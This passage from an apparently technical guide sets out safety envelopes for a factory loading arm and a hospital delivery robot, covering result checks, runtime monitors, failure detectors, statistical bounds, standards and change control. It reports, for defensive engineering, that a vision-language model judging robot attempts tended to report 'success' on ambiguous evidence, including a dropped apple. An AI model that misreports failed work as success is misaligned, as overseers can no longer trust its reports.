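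In a test on a real robot, one program placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them and then declared the task complete. Similarly, the hospital robot could pick up, carry and put down a box without a fault but leave it on the wrong ward. The envelope therefore needs a postcondition for the whole errand as well as for each skill.

### Unsafe success

An unsafe success is an action that achieves its intended change but breaks a limit, condition or prohibition on the way, or causes some other harm. For a delivery of morphine, the possible outcomes are:

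| | No rule broken and no harm | A rule broken or harm done |
|---|---|---|
| Box delivered | Safe success: the nurse receives the sealed box | Unsafe success: she receives it, but the robot drove through an isolation area |
| Box not delivered | Safe failure: the robot waits in a lay-by with the box | Unsafe failure: the robot leaves the box in a public corridor |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* defines its aim, "sustained safe success", as completing tasks reliably while keeping physical, semantic, procedural and operational risks within acceptable bounds. If the hospital robot completes 950 of 1,000 deliveries and 30 of those are unsafe, its completion rate is 95% but its safe success rate is 92%. Reporting only the completion rate would reward the robot for taking the short cut through the isolation area. A safe failure is usually better than an unsafe delivery, since a nurse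 can fetch the box from the lay-by.

A check at the end can't find every unsafe success. Once the robot has stopped, the check can't detect that it drove too fast past a patient, or that it knocked someone's crutch if nobody reported it. The result check therefore has to include the record of conditions the robot monitored during the action. If that record has a ten-second gap, a delivery may be complete, but it doesn't qualify as a safe success.

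### Checks in factories and hospitals

Factories have long verified results with simple physical measurements, and robotic screwdriving is a good example. Suppose a screw advances 1 mm per turn, has to go in 8 mm and should end up tightened to 10 N·m. The screwdriver measures both torque and angle, because either one alone can mislead:

| Torque | Rotation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 10 N·m | 8 turns | The screw is seated |
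| Reaches 10 N·m | 3 turns | The thread has jammed, and the head is 5 mm too high |
| Stays below 10 N·m | 10 turns | The thread has stripped, or a part is missing |

A check on torque alone would accept the jammed screw. Even both measurements together would accept a screw of the right size made of the wrong steel. Every check has a blind spot of this kind, and the envelope should record it beside the check:

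| Check | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the gripper | The arm is holding one blank, not two | A missing 50 g part, if the scale is accurate only to 100 g |
| Part-present sensor | Something is in the fixture | A wrong part, or the right one upside down |
| Vision inspection | Shape, orientation and label | Anything hidden, such as the depth of a hole |
| Recipient's badge | Someone with this badge took the box | A borrowed badge |
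| Door sensor | The door is latched | A person locked inside |
| Tilt sensor in the tray | The container stayed upright | A leaking lid |

The tilt sensor has to record throughout the trip, because a photo on arrival shows only that the container is upright at that point. A visitor may have set it upright after it fell over in the lift.

Service robots have fewer ready-made checks than factory robots because places like hospitals have no fixtures that hold each object in a known position. Adding a sensor to the building is often the cheapest remedy. For example, a switch that detects a box on the right shelf of the drug cupboard is easier to test than a model that recognises the box in a photo.

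### Checking while the robot can still go back

For an irreversible action, a check afterwards can only document the damage. When the hospital robot has dropped a tissue sample into the clinical waste, reading the label on the next camera image doesn't bring the sample back. The check has to come before the last step that the robot can still undo:

1. The robot picks up the sample container.
2. It scans the label and compares the number with the disposal order.
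3. It holds the container above the bin and confirms that it is the right bin.
4. It opens the gripper.

Up to the third step, the robot can return the container to the shelf. The scan result is both a postcondition of picking up the right sample and a precondition of letting go. The loading arm's seating check comes just before the spindle starts, while it can still prevent the cutter from hitting a tilted blank, which can ruin both the cutter and the blank. If 1 blank in 200 is tilted and the check detects 95% of these, it will prevent 95 collisions in 20,000 parts.

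Checking results is harder in long tasks because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes, an early mistake may become apparent only after the robot has touched something or has few ways left to recover. Software that blocks a message leaves nothing behind, as Qin and colleagues point out, whereas dropping an object has a lasting physical effect.

The people writing the envelope can sometimes delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. The robot could put samples for disposal in a locked tray that staff empty a day later, so that a mistake can be reversed until then. A screwdriver can make the first two turns slowly and at low torque, which reveals a crossed thread before it ruins the part.

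### What ROS 2 action monitors check

In the robotics framework ROS 2, an "action" is a long-running operation such as driving to a room. One program sends a goal, and another, the action server, accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result such as "succeeded" or "aborted". These messages travel through five channels. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor that intercepts all five and uses each goal's identification number to group its messages. A separate program checks the sequence of events against formal rules.

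Their example is a simulated mobile robot with an arm, under three rules:

- The robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position.
- It may not start a new arm movement while it is driving.
- It may not open its gripper while it is driving.

In one test, the robot was carrying a box when a request to open the gripper arrived. The robot dropped the box without the monitor, but with it the gripper stayed closed and the robot drove on to its destination. The monitor can reject a request before the action server receives it. Once the server has accepted a goal, the monitor has to cancel that goal, because hiding the progress messages wouldn't stop the robot. The tests covered two scenarios, so they show that the mechanism works but not how reliable it is.

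These rules concern the order of events and the position of the arm. Whether an action succeeded is something the monitor takes from the action server, which means that it answers only whether the command finished. But the same software can also read ordinary sensor channels, so an integrator could add a postcondition to the rules:

G(the door skill reports "succeeded" → the latch sensor reads "engaged")

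If a result breaks a rule, the monitor replaces it with "aborted" before passing it on. The planner would then never receive a false "succeeded" for the supply-room door. Paltrinieri and Ferrando didn't test this use, which is an extrapolation from their design. The added delay should be tolerable for errands that take minutes. In a benchmark with very short actions, the monitor added about 5 to 8 ms per action in the simplest set-up, but 400 actions spread over 20 pairs of programs took 8.8 s with the monitor and 0.9 s without it.

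### Detectors that watch a policy at work

For tasks such as folding a towel, where a latch sensor can't show whether the robot succeeded, researchers train detectors to recognise failure from the robot's data. Some run during the action, so that the robot can stop early, and others run on a recording of the finished attempt.

*SAFE* (2025) looks inside the policy. A learned policy computes long lists of numbers before it outputs a movement, and these numbers turned out to be similar in failing runs even when the tasks were different. The method has four steps:

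1. The developers collect successful and failed runs and label each run as a whole.
2. They train a small network to convert the policy's internal numbers at each moment into a score between 0 and 1.
3. During a new run, the software adds up the scores.
4. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which varies over the course of the run.

Conformal prediction, the technique behind KnowNo, sets the detector's threshold from successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm, as long as new runs resemble the old ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

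The study's measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The detector averaged 78% over four combinations of policy and simulator on tasks outside its training data, compared with 74% for the best alternative. It also did best on a real arm across 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The detector takes less than a millisecond per step, so speed isn't an obstacle.

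Collecting examples of failures is expensive, and nobody can collect every kind. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore trained detectors on successful runs alone. The detectors score how far the robot's current situation departs from those runs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes accepted, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. These averages use whichever of several scoring methods did best in each case. A hospital would have to choose one method in advance, so it should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

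The detectors raised many false alarms when conditions changed. Some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones, when the towel was crumpled at the start or had an unfamiliar colour. Recalibrating them with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but the robot has to produce those runs first.

Different signals detect different failures. In *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a signal based on the consistency of successive movements worked well when the robot became jerky, while a signal based on the policy's internal state was better at catching a robot that kept retrying the same action. Combining signals usually catches more failures but also increases false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) paired a consistency check with a model that analyzes video of the robot. Together they detected every failure in the tests but flagged 13% of successful runs.

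### Models that judge a finished attempt

A general vision-language model, which accepts images and text, can judge from a recording whether an action succeeded, without access to the robot's policy. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%.

The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. None scored above 60% on a set of precise assembly tasks. This is a serious limitation for the loading arm, because a blank that sits 1 mm too high looks almost the same as one that is seated. Four of the sources also recorded force, torque or sound, but the models received only images and the instruction. The pressure sensor in the chuck is probably still the better check for contact.

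The researchers examined one model's reasoning and found that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model reported that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. More reasoning didn't seem to fix this, because the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its correct ones. Cropping the image to the relevant region raised the best model's score by only about 2 percentage points.

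A detector can also be useless despite a high published accuracy. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to find robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so labeling every attempt a failure would have scored about the same. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, RoboFAC-7B flagged all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes. An integrator should always ask how often a detector misses failures and how often it flags successes.

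Some newer detectors do much better on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 attempts by the type of robot arm in the test's main data set. The area under the ROC curve fell from 99.3% to 89.0% on robots and laboratories new to the model, slightly below the 90.0% of the model before its special training. According to Google's own account (Hansen and Xu), its latest robotics model evaluates raw video instead of still images to catch spills, slips and misalignments. Google DeepMind (2026) tested an earlier version with one camera view and with several, but used different examples for each, so we can't tell from the two scores how much extra cameras help.

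### How many alarms are real

Most of these tests contain about as many failures as successes. In a working hospital, failures should be much rarer, which changes what an alarm is worth. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions and 50 of them fail. A detector catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
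| Successful actions | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |

The detector misses 10 failures, and only 40 of its 87.5 alarms (about 46%) are real. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5%, well above the best result in Navasardyan and colleagues' comparison. A detector that correctly classified 77% of failures and 77% of successes would miss 11 or 12 failures, and only 15% of its alarms would be real.

The detector is still useful because when it raises no alarm, the probability that the action failed drops from 5% to about 1.1%. But as the robot improves, a smaller share of the detector's alarms are real. If only 5 actions in 1,000 failed, the 87.5% detector would catch 4 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly 1 alarm in 13 would be real.

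A second detector can help in opposite ways, depending on how the integrator combines the two. If both have the same error rates and make independent errors, the results for 1,000 actions are:

| Rule | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Alarm only if both agree | 18 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Alarm if either one fires | 2 | 92.6 | 34% |

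For a glove delivery, the hospital might have the robot look again only if both indicate a failure, since a missed failure does little harm. For a drug delivery, an indication from either one should be enough to make the robot look again before it leaves. But as with combined sensors, the errors are rarely independent. When Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three strongest models by voting, balanced accuracy rose only from 76% to 78%.

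### Using verified results to widen an envelope

Verified results are also the best reason to give a robot more freedom. Suppose the nurse in charge has to approve every opening of the linen-store doors at night, and the hospital wants to replace her approval with automatic conditions. As with the scanner tests, a robot with a failure rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent trials in a row. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

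*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is about 1%. Lower bounds take much longer to establish:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Duration at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 300 | 15 days |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 months |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | About 4 years |

According to Navasardyan and colleagues, researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real trials. A robot that succeeds in all 30 could still have a failure rate of 9%. When a robot delivers drugs, even a 1% failure rate may be far too high, and no hospital will wait four years for a better estimate. Hospitals therefore need a reliable way to check each delivery instead of relying on the robot's past record.

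Several mistakes can make the bound look better than it is:

- The trials aren't independent. If the robot opens the same 30 doors ten times each, and a door that works once always works, the hospital has only 30 real trials and a bound of about 10%.
- The check misses failures. If it detects only 80% of them, 300 trials without a detected failure give a bound of about 1.2%.
- The hospital starts counting again after every failure. A robot that fails 1 time in 100 will eventually produce 300 successes in a row.
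- The count includes unsafe successes. A door that the robot opened by pushing a patient aside belongs among the failures.
- The nurse refused the difficult cases. If she turned down 20 of 320 requests because a bed was in the way, the robot has never tried those cases, and it will meet them once nobody has to approve.

The last mistake is easy to overlook because the nurse's approval made the trials easier as well as safe. Before removing the approval requirement, the hospital should turn the nurse's reasons for refusing into conditions and test those too.

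The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. Three hundred openings of linen-store doors justify a wider envelope entry for those doors, at those hours, with that gripper and software, but not for the medicine-room door, even if it is the same model, because a failure there has different consequences.

The hospital should also decide in advance what would narrow the envelope again. It could restore the nurse's approval after any unsafe success, or after two failures of any kind in the next 300 openings. The chance of at least two failures in 300 openings would be about 80% if the true failure rate were 1%, but only about 4% if it were 0.1%, so a reliable robot would rarely lose its new permission by bad luck.

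## Two complete envelopes: a factory arm and a hospital delivery robot

A hospital that has justified one new permission with 300 door openings still has to make it consistent with the rest of the envelope. Two entries can each be sensible and still leave a gap between them, and the easiest way to find such gaps is to work through an incident using the whole envelope. The envelopes below, for the loading arm and the hospital robot, use the same fields. Values marked † come from a manufacturer's manual. The others are illustrative, though many follow from the calculations in earlier sections.

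### The loading arm

The physical limits follow the safety functions in Hyundai Robotics' manual. These functions can restrict a robot's position, orientation, speed, force and momentum. How to use them depends on how often someone needs to be near the arm.

Fogliazza and colleagues, who built an experimental cell shared by people and a robot, classify applications by how often people need access and how much kinetic energy the robot has. They describe machine tending, the loading arm's job, as work with infrequent access and low to medium kinetic energy. Limiting the force all day is often inefficient for such work because the robot stays slow even when nobody is near. Suppose the worker spends 40 seconds at the tray every 20 minutes. If the arm always moved slowly enough for clamped contact with a 12 kg blank (0.18 m/s), each movement would take more than five times as long as at 1 m/s.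 Slowing down only when someone is near makes more sense.

Fogliazza and colleagues also warn that people who need frequent access to a fenced robot will be tempted to bypass the fence. In their own cell, the researchers gave each working area an identifier so that they could assess every kind of interaction separately. The arm's envelope therefore treats the tray and the machine tool as two areas.

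| Field | Loading arm, envelope version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Arm 3 with gripper G1 (2 kg); controller software 5.2; checksum of the safety settings on file |
| Place | Tray area, open to the worker; machine-tool area, behind a fence |
| Users | One trained worker at the tray; trained technicians; no public |
| Physical limits | Base joint 120° to either side; 400 mm reach over the tray; 1 m/s, or 250 mm/s† during teaching; blanks up to 12 kg; rated load 15 kg including the gripper |
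| Perception limits | The scanner detects legs in a plane near the floor, 50 times a second. It can't detect a head or hand above that plane |
| General triggers | Person closer than 1.42 m at 1 m/s, or 0.68 m at 0.25 m/s: slow down. Person within 0.48 m: stand still. Unexpected force above 50 N: stop. Air pressure below 4 bar with a blank in the gripper: lower it within 3 s |
| Default rule | Everything not listed is prohibited |

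The general triggers apply to every action in the next table.

| Action | Set | Conditions | Approver | Further triggers | Result check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Return to the rest position with an empty gripper | Permitted | None | None | None | Joint angles within 1° of the rest position |
| A2. Pick up a blank | Conditional | Approved part; the gripper's chip reads "G1" | None | Over 12.2 kg: put it back and call the worker | Weight within 0.2 kg of the listed value |
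| A3. Place a blank in the chuck | Conditional | Spindle stopped; chuck empty | None | Blank not seated: reseat once, then call the worker | Gap of 0.05 mm or less |
| A4. Remove a finished part | Conditional | Spindle stopped; free place on the output tray | None | Part stuck: let go and call the worker | Chuck empty; part on the output tray |
| A5. Restart after a collision | Approval-required | Gripper inspected; nobody in the cell | Shift supervisor | Any alarm: stop | One empty cycle at 250 mm/s without an alarm |
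| A6. Load a new type of part | Approval-required | Weight, shape and sharp edges on file | Production engineer | Pause after each of the first ten parts | The worker measures the first part |
| A7. Hand a blank to the worker | Prohibited | – | – | Someone pulls at the blank: stop and keep hold of it | The blank is still in the gripper |
| A8. Load a cracked blank | Prohibited | – | – | The camera can't rule out a crack: set the blank aside | Blank in the reject box |

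OSHA points out that complex robot programs contain actions so rare that people don't expect them. The arm returns a blank to the tray only when the blank is too heavy, so the worker may go weeks without seeing that movement. A warning light beforehand would help.

### A heavier gripper and a worker at the tray

A technician replaces gripper G1 with G2, which weighs 6 kg, for a new order. The worker is leaning over the tray to free a jammed blank. From the control panel, the technician sees the worker standing at the tray as usual and presses start.

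1. The arm's first movement is back to the rest position. Line A1 decides, and it permits the movement. This is the first wrong answer, because the gripper's chip matters only in line A2, when the arm is about to pick up a blank.
2. The scanner measures 0.9 m to the worker's legs. At that distance, the separation formula allows 0.50 m/s, so the arm starts moving.
3. The worker's head is 0.6 m further forward than their legs, which leaves 0.3 m between the head and the arm. Even a stationary arm shouldn't start moving with someone that close. The distance trigger has given the second wrong answer, although the perception row already states that the scanner can't detect a head.
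4. The gripper can hit the worker's face at 0.50 m/s, more than three times the speed that Zanella and colleagues calculated for a lighter arm.
5. If the gripper comes down on the worker's hand instead, the arm reacts late. As with an overweight blank, the unexpected 4 kg hides part of the hand's push, so the hand has to push with about 89 N before the 50 N trigger stops the arm.

A momentum limit would also be wrong. If the controller assumes an effective mass of 12 kg when the actual value is 16 kg, the arm can exceed the intended limit by a third.

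If nobody had been at the tray, the arm would have reached its rest position and tried to pick up a blank, and line A2 would have refused. A trial run in an empty cell would therefore make the envelope look as if it handled a changed gripper correctly. Version 1.1 needs three repairs:

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper identity | Condition for picking up a blank | Condition for every movement |
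| Distance from the arm to the worker's legs | 1.42 m at 1 m/s; standstill within 0.48 m | 2.02 m at 1 m/s; standstill within 1.08 m |
| First movement after a tool change | Not listed | Approval-required. Approver: the integrator's technician. Limit: 250 mm/s with an enabling device. Result check: an 8 kg test weight reads 7.8 to 8.2 kg |

The new distances add 0.6 m for leaning. The arm now stands still whenever the worker is at the tray, so it loses about 3% of its working time. This loss is small because the worker visits so rarely, and the change needs no new sensor.

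The test weight is a quick way to find wrong tool data. If G2 is fitted but the settings are for G1, the weight would read as 12 kg, but the test can't detect a wrong tool shape. The Hyundai manual has separate sections for tool data and for modelling the tool in the safety layout, so a technician who updates one probably still has to update the other, and the approver should check both.

With version 1.1, the chip reads "G2" and the arm doesn't move. When the technician asks for approval, the integrator calculates that G2 and a 12 kg blank weigh 18 kg together, 3 kg more than the arm's rated load. The arm can use G2 only for blanks up to 9 kg, so the technician has to refit G1 for the heavier ones.

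### ISO 13482 and UL 3300

The closest standards for the hospital robot, which ISO 10218 doesn't cover, are ISO 13482 and UL 3300.

The published edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014. DIN's project entry, *Robotics*, lists its subject as personal care robots and the revision's as service robots. This second edition covers personal, professional and commercial use, sets requirements for physical contact with people, and adds information on functional safety. ISO's project page, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, lists it as a final draft in the approval phase. iTeh's standards catalogue shows that this stage began on 24 July 2025 and marks the edition as not published. However, Intertek's webinar page, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026". Anyone writing an envelope should check ISO's catalogue before citing either edition and record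 the edition in the envelope.

UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. ULSE, which develops UL standards, published the first edition on 14 May 2024, according to its listing, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024). The online store of ANSI, the US standards institute, gives 16 April 2025 as the date of the same 2024 edition. The standard may change, since *TC 3300 Proposal Review Virtual Meeting* (2025), a notice from the US consumer safety agency CPSC, announced a discussion of proposals for it in September 2025.

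OSHA (2025) proposed in September to add UL 3300 to the standards that recognised laboratories may use to test and certify products for American workplaces. PRIA's *UL LLC Levels Up*, a summary of the final notice, reports that the change took effect on 31 December 2025.

According to ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), UL 3300 covers commercial service robots that work without trained people intervening, but excludes robots intended to treat people, steady them or move them in hospitals. The delivery robot therefore appears to fall within the standard as long as its envelope prohibits pushing occupied beds and supporting patients. If the hospital permitted either action, it would probably need a different standard.

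ANSI adds that robots integrated in security or life safety systems may need to meet further requirements. Links to locked rooms and fire doors could count as integration. ISO 13482 isn't intended for medical applications. Carrying a sealed box of medicine is probably transport rather than a medical application, but the manufacturer should confirm this.

### The hospital robot

*Operational Safety*, a chapter of the manual for Omron's HD-1500 transport robot, shows how much a hospital differs from the places most mobile robots are built for. The chapter allows only trained people who understand the robot to be near it. It also treats any place with less than 500 mm between the robot's side and a wall as a hazard zone, because a person might not be able to escape. The operator has to mark these zones, and the robot has to drive more slowly there and give extra warnings.

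A hospital can't train its visitors, but it can apply the clearance rule. A robot 0.6 m wide needs a corridor at least 1.6 m wide to leave 500 mm on both sides, so the earlier corridor limit of 1.5 m is too low for full speed. In a lift less than 1.6 m wide, someone standing beside the robot could be trapped against the wall, so the robot should ride alone.

The stop trigger also needs correcting. At 1 m/s, a threshold of 0.8 m was enough for an empty robot, but one carrying 50 kg needs 0.95 m to stop, so the envelope uses 1.1 m. The entries for doors, lifts, medicines and remote help are illustrative and do not reproduce any particular hospital's rules.

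| Field | Hospital robot, envelope version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Robot 12; gripper H1; recorded versions of the safety software, language model, vision model and map |
| Place | Corridors and wards 1 to 6; lift B; slopes up to 5%; no unprotected stairs |
| Users | Nurses, pharmacists and porters with a badge. Patients, visitors and children may be nearby without any training |
| Physical limits | 1 m/s on level floors; 0.3 m/s on ramps, at doors and where there is less than 500 mm† on either side; load up to 50 kg; 30 N on door handles |
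| Perception limits | The base scanner detects a 70 mm cylinder up to 3 m away, in a plane 190 mm above the floor. It can miss glass, drip poles and anything below the plane. The arm camera locates lever handles from 0.4 to 1.2 m away |
| General triggers | Object within 1.1 m at 1 m/s: stop. Position uncertain by more than 15 cm: stop and call a technician. More than 50 N downwards on the arm: lock the wheels, hold still and call a nurse |
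| Default rule | Unlisted skills are prohibited; listed skills applied to unlisted objects are approval-required |

| Action | Set | Conditions | Approver | Further triggers | Result check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1. Drive to the charging dock | Permitted | None | None | None | Charging current within 30 s |
| H2. Deliver supplies, including medicines that aren't controlled drugs | Conditional | Current order from staff; item on the supply list | None | Nobody accepts within 5 min: call the ward | Recipient's badge or shelf sensor |
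| H3. Use lift B | Conditional | Lift in service and empty | None | Person steps in: stop and let them out. No lift for 2 min: call the ward | Lift system and map show the same floor |
| H4. Open the ward 4 supply-room door | Conditional from 07:00 to 19:00, otherwise approval-required | Current order for the room; no object within 0.7 m of the swing; at least 110 lux at the handle | Nurse in charge at night | Three failed attempts: back away and call the ward | Door latched within 10 s; nobody locked inside |
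| H5. Carry a controlled drug | Approval-required | Sealed box; one named trip; 15 min | Nurse in charge of the receiving ward | Seal broken or route changed: stop and ask again | Seal number and recipient's badge |
| H6. Follow a remote operator's driving commands | Approval-required | Up to 0.3 m/s; live video; scanner's stop zone active | Nurse in charge of the area | Connection lost for 0.5 s: stop | The robot confirms its position before it takes over again |
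| H7. Push an occupied bed or support a person | Prohibited | – | – | A person holds on to the robot: hold still and call a nurse | A nurse confirms that the person is safe |
| H8. Enter an isolation area | Prohibited | – | – | Area closed during a trip: stop at the boundary and plan again | Position record shows no entry |

### A visitor, a medicine and a broken lift

At 13:40, the hospital robot is in the ground-floor lobby with a sealed box of antibiotics for a patient on ward 4. The dose is due at 14:00. Lift B is out of service. A visitor tells the robot that the patient is his mother, that she has moved to ward 2 on the ground floor, and that it should take the medicine there.

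1. Line H3 decides about the lift. Its condition is false, so the robot stays out and calls the ward after two minutes. That is correct, but the envelope gives no answer about what comes next. It doesn't specify where the robot should wait, who may take the box or how long the robot should keep trying.
2. The language model now proposes delivering the box to ward 2. Line H2 decides, and both of its conditions are true. The item is on the supply list, and the staff order for it is still current. The envelope lets the robot follow the visitor's instruction, which is the first wrong answer.
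3. The lobby also has a lift for beds, lift C. Using a lift is a listed skill and lift C is an unlisted object, so the default rule requires approval. No approver is listed for this case, so the robot has nobody to ask.

Line H2 requires an order but doesn't require the destination to match it. The mistake is easy to overlook because the condition sounds strict. Line H5 would have blocked the same delivery if the drug had been morphine, since the nurse's approval covers one named trip. The hospital had thought carefully about controlled drugs but put every other medicine in the same category as dressings and linen. An ordinary antibiotic delivered to the wrong ward can still do harm, because its patient may miss a dose or someone else may receive it.

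The visitor may be telling the truth, so the robot shouldn't ignore him either. It should treat his statement as a report for staff to check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends the principle of least privilege, which gives each user and piece of software only the capabilities that their role requires. A visitor should be able to stop the robot, make it move aside and have it call a member of staff, but he doesn't need to be able to change an order.

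| Situation | Entry in version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Carrying medicines that aren't controlled drugs | Conditional. The item, patient and destination match the order. Only a nurse or pharmacist with a badge can change the order |
| Lift unavailable for 2 min | Obligation. Drive to the waiting bay, keep the box locked, and inform the ward and the pharmacy. A badge holder may take the box. If nobody accepts within 8 min, return to the pharmacy |
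| Unlisted lift | Approval-required. Approver: the building manager on duty. Prohibited during a fire alarm |
| Other unlisted objects | Approval-required. Approver: the nurse in charge of the area |
| Request from someone without a badge | Permitted: stop, move aside, call staff. Prohibited: change an order, or confirm a patient's name, ward or medicine |

At 13:42, the robot moves to the waiting bay and sends a message with the box's location, the dose time and the visitor's unconfirmed report that the patient has moved. If the patient record confirms the move, the pharmacist changes the order and the robot delivers the box on the ground floor without needing the lift. Otherwise, a porter can carry it upstairs. If nobody has accepted by 13:50, the robot returns to the pharmacy, where staff have ten minutes left to arrange another way to deliver the box.

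The last entry also protects the patient's privacy. A helpful language model could easily tell the visitor that the medicine is for his mother on ward 4, and she may not want to see him.

### How the two envelopes differ

The factory envelope failed because it had the wrong values for the mass of the gripper and the distance to the worker. Both can be measured, and a chip, a test weight and a longer distance fixed the errors. The hospital envelope failed because it didn't specify who could change the destination. The robot's sensors were accurate, and it had the right box, a valid order and the correct status of the lift, so a better scanner wouldn't have prevented the failure.

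In the tables, six of the arm's eight lines can be decided without knowing who is giving the instruction, while four of the delivery robot's eight depend on who ordered, approved or accepted something. The arm also handles a fixed list of parts, whereas the delivery robot will keep encountering objects that nobody has listed. These are differences of degree, since the arm still needs a supervisor after a collision and the delivery robot still needs a stopping distance.

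Stopping does more harm in the hospital. The factory makes fewer parts if the loading arm stops for an hour, but a patient may go without a dose due at 14:00 if the delivery robot stops in the lobby. The hospital robot's envelope therefore needs more entries about what happens after a refusal.

Training is the biggest difference between the two settings. The factory can teach one worker what the warning light means and test whether they remember. In the hospital, some people can't read a sign or understand a floor marking. UL 3300 takes account of such "vulnerable persons", whom ULSE defines as people at greater risk because of age, literacy, a physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. An envelope that relies on warnings doesn't protect them, so the protection has to come from the robot's own limits, the building or trained staff.

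### When an envelope stops being valid

The gripper incident began with a change that nobody had treated as a change to the envelope. Each envelope therefore needs a validity block, which lists the changes that suspend it and the people who must sign before it applies again. This one covers both robots:

| Change | Example | What is suspended until review | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A heavier gripper on the arm; a longer one on the hospital robot | All arm movement, except at up to 250 mm/s with an enabling device | Integrator and the site's safety officer |
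| Safety software or settings | The checksum differs from the recorded value | All automatic operation | Integrator and safety officer |
| Model | A new version of the language or vision model | Every line in which the model plans or checks an action | Integrator and safety officer |
| Site | A new glass partition; a tray moved 0.2 m closer to the arm | All lines for that area | Safety officer, and the integrator if a distance or sensor is affected |
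| Task | A new type of part; meal deliveries | The new action only | Production engineer or head of nursing, and the integrator |
| People | A staff corridor opens to visitors | All lines for that corridor | Head of nursing and safety officer |
| Incident | Contact with a person; a medicine on the wrong ward | The action involved | Safety officer, after someone has found the cause |
| Time | Twelve months without a review | All automatic operation | Everyone who signed the original |

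Requiring two signatures helps because the person who wants a change is often a poor judge of it. A production manager who needs faster cycles shouldn't be able to approve, on their own, a shorter separation distance. If a change affects the manufacturer's safety functions, the manufacturer has to sign too.

American standards now give users some of these duties. According to The Robot Report, Part 3 of the industrial robot standard R15.06, approved on 7 October 2025, covers user requirements that the ISO standards leave out. ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a similar part of R15.08, the mobile robot standard, under which users manage changes to the application and its operating environment. Changes to the environment are easy to neglect, because the builder who puts up a partition doesn't work on the robot and may not know it exists. R15.08 is meant for industry, but a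 hospital can adopt the same practice by adding a question about robot routes to its building permits.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analysing the impact of each change to decide how much review it needs. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body, its authority or the hazards people face may require a new evaluation of the whole system. For example, replacing a worn scanner with the same model calls for a new test with the cylinder. Letting the robot carry controlled drugs at night calls for a review of who is on duty, who can approve and where the robot waits.

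Retrained skills are hard to review because nobody can read the difference between the old and new versions. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues tested an automatic gate that admits a new version only if it performs well enough in separate test runs. In simulation, the gate rejected all 12 deliberately degraded versions, though the researchers acknowledge that the gate's calibration nearly guaranteed this result. It also rejected 22.5% of the sound versions. At that rate, if a supplier sent a hospital 12 sound updates a year, the gate would reject two or three.

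That drawback seems acceptable, because finding a bad update after release is harder. A detector that watched for falling performance caught only nine of the 12. A hospital that installed every update and waited for problems could therefore miss a quarter of the bad ones, and it would catch the rest only after using them near patients.

The supplier's reported success rate is also weak evidence that an update will work well. When Qin and colleagues varied only the random starting point within one training method, the best success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. The integrator should ask for results from several training runs, not just the best one, and test the exact version that will run on the robot.

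Every approved change gives the envelope a new version number. When the robot starts, it compares its gripper, checksum, models and map with the identity row, and any difference suspends the lines in the validity block. If a language model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can replace it at any time without touching the robot. The hospital should therefore require a fixed version in the contract, and the robot should check the version with every request. The record of each action should include the envelope's version, so that anyone investigating the antibiotics can tell whether the robot followed version 1.0 or 1.1.

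Suspension must not freeze a robot mid-task. If the checksum changes while the arm is holding a blank, the arm still has to put the blank down, so its obligations stay in force after its permissions lapse. It is simpler to install updates only when the arm is empty and at its rest position, or when the hospital robot is at its dock.

Restoring an earlier version also needs a review. Qin and colleagues point out that restoring an old skill brings back its former settings but not the environment it was trained for. Suppose the hospital's new navigation software performs badly in September, and a technician restores the March version along with its map. That software worked well in the spring, but its map lacks the glass partition built in June.
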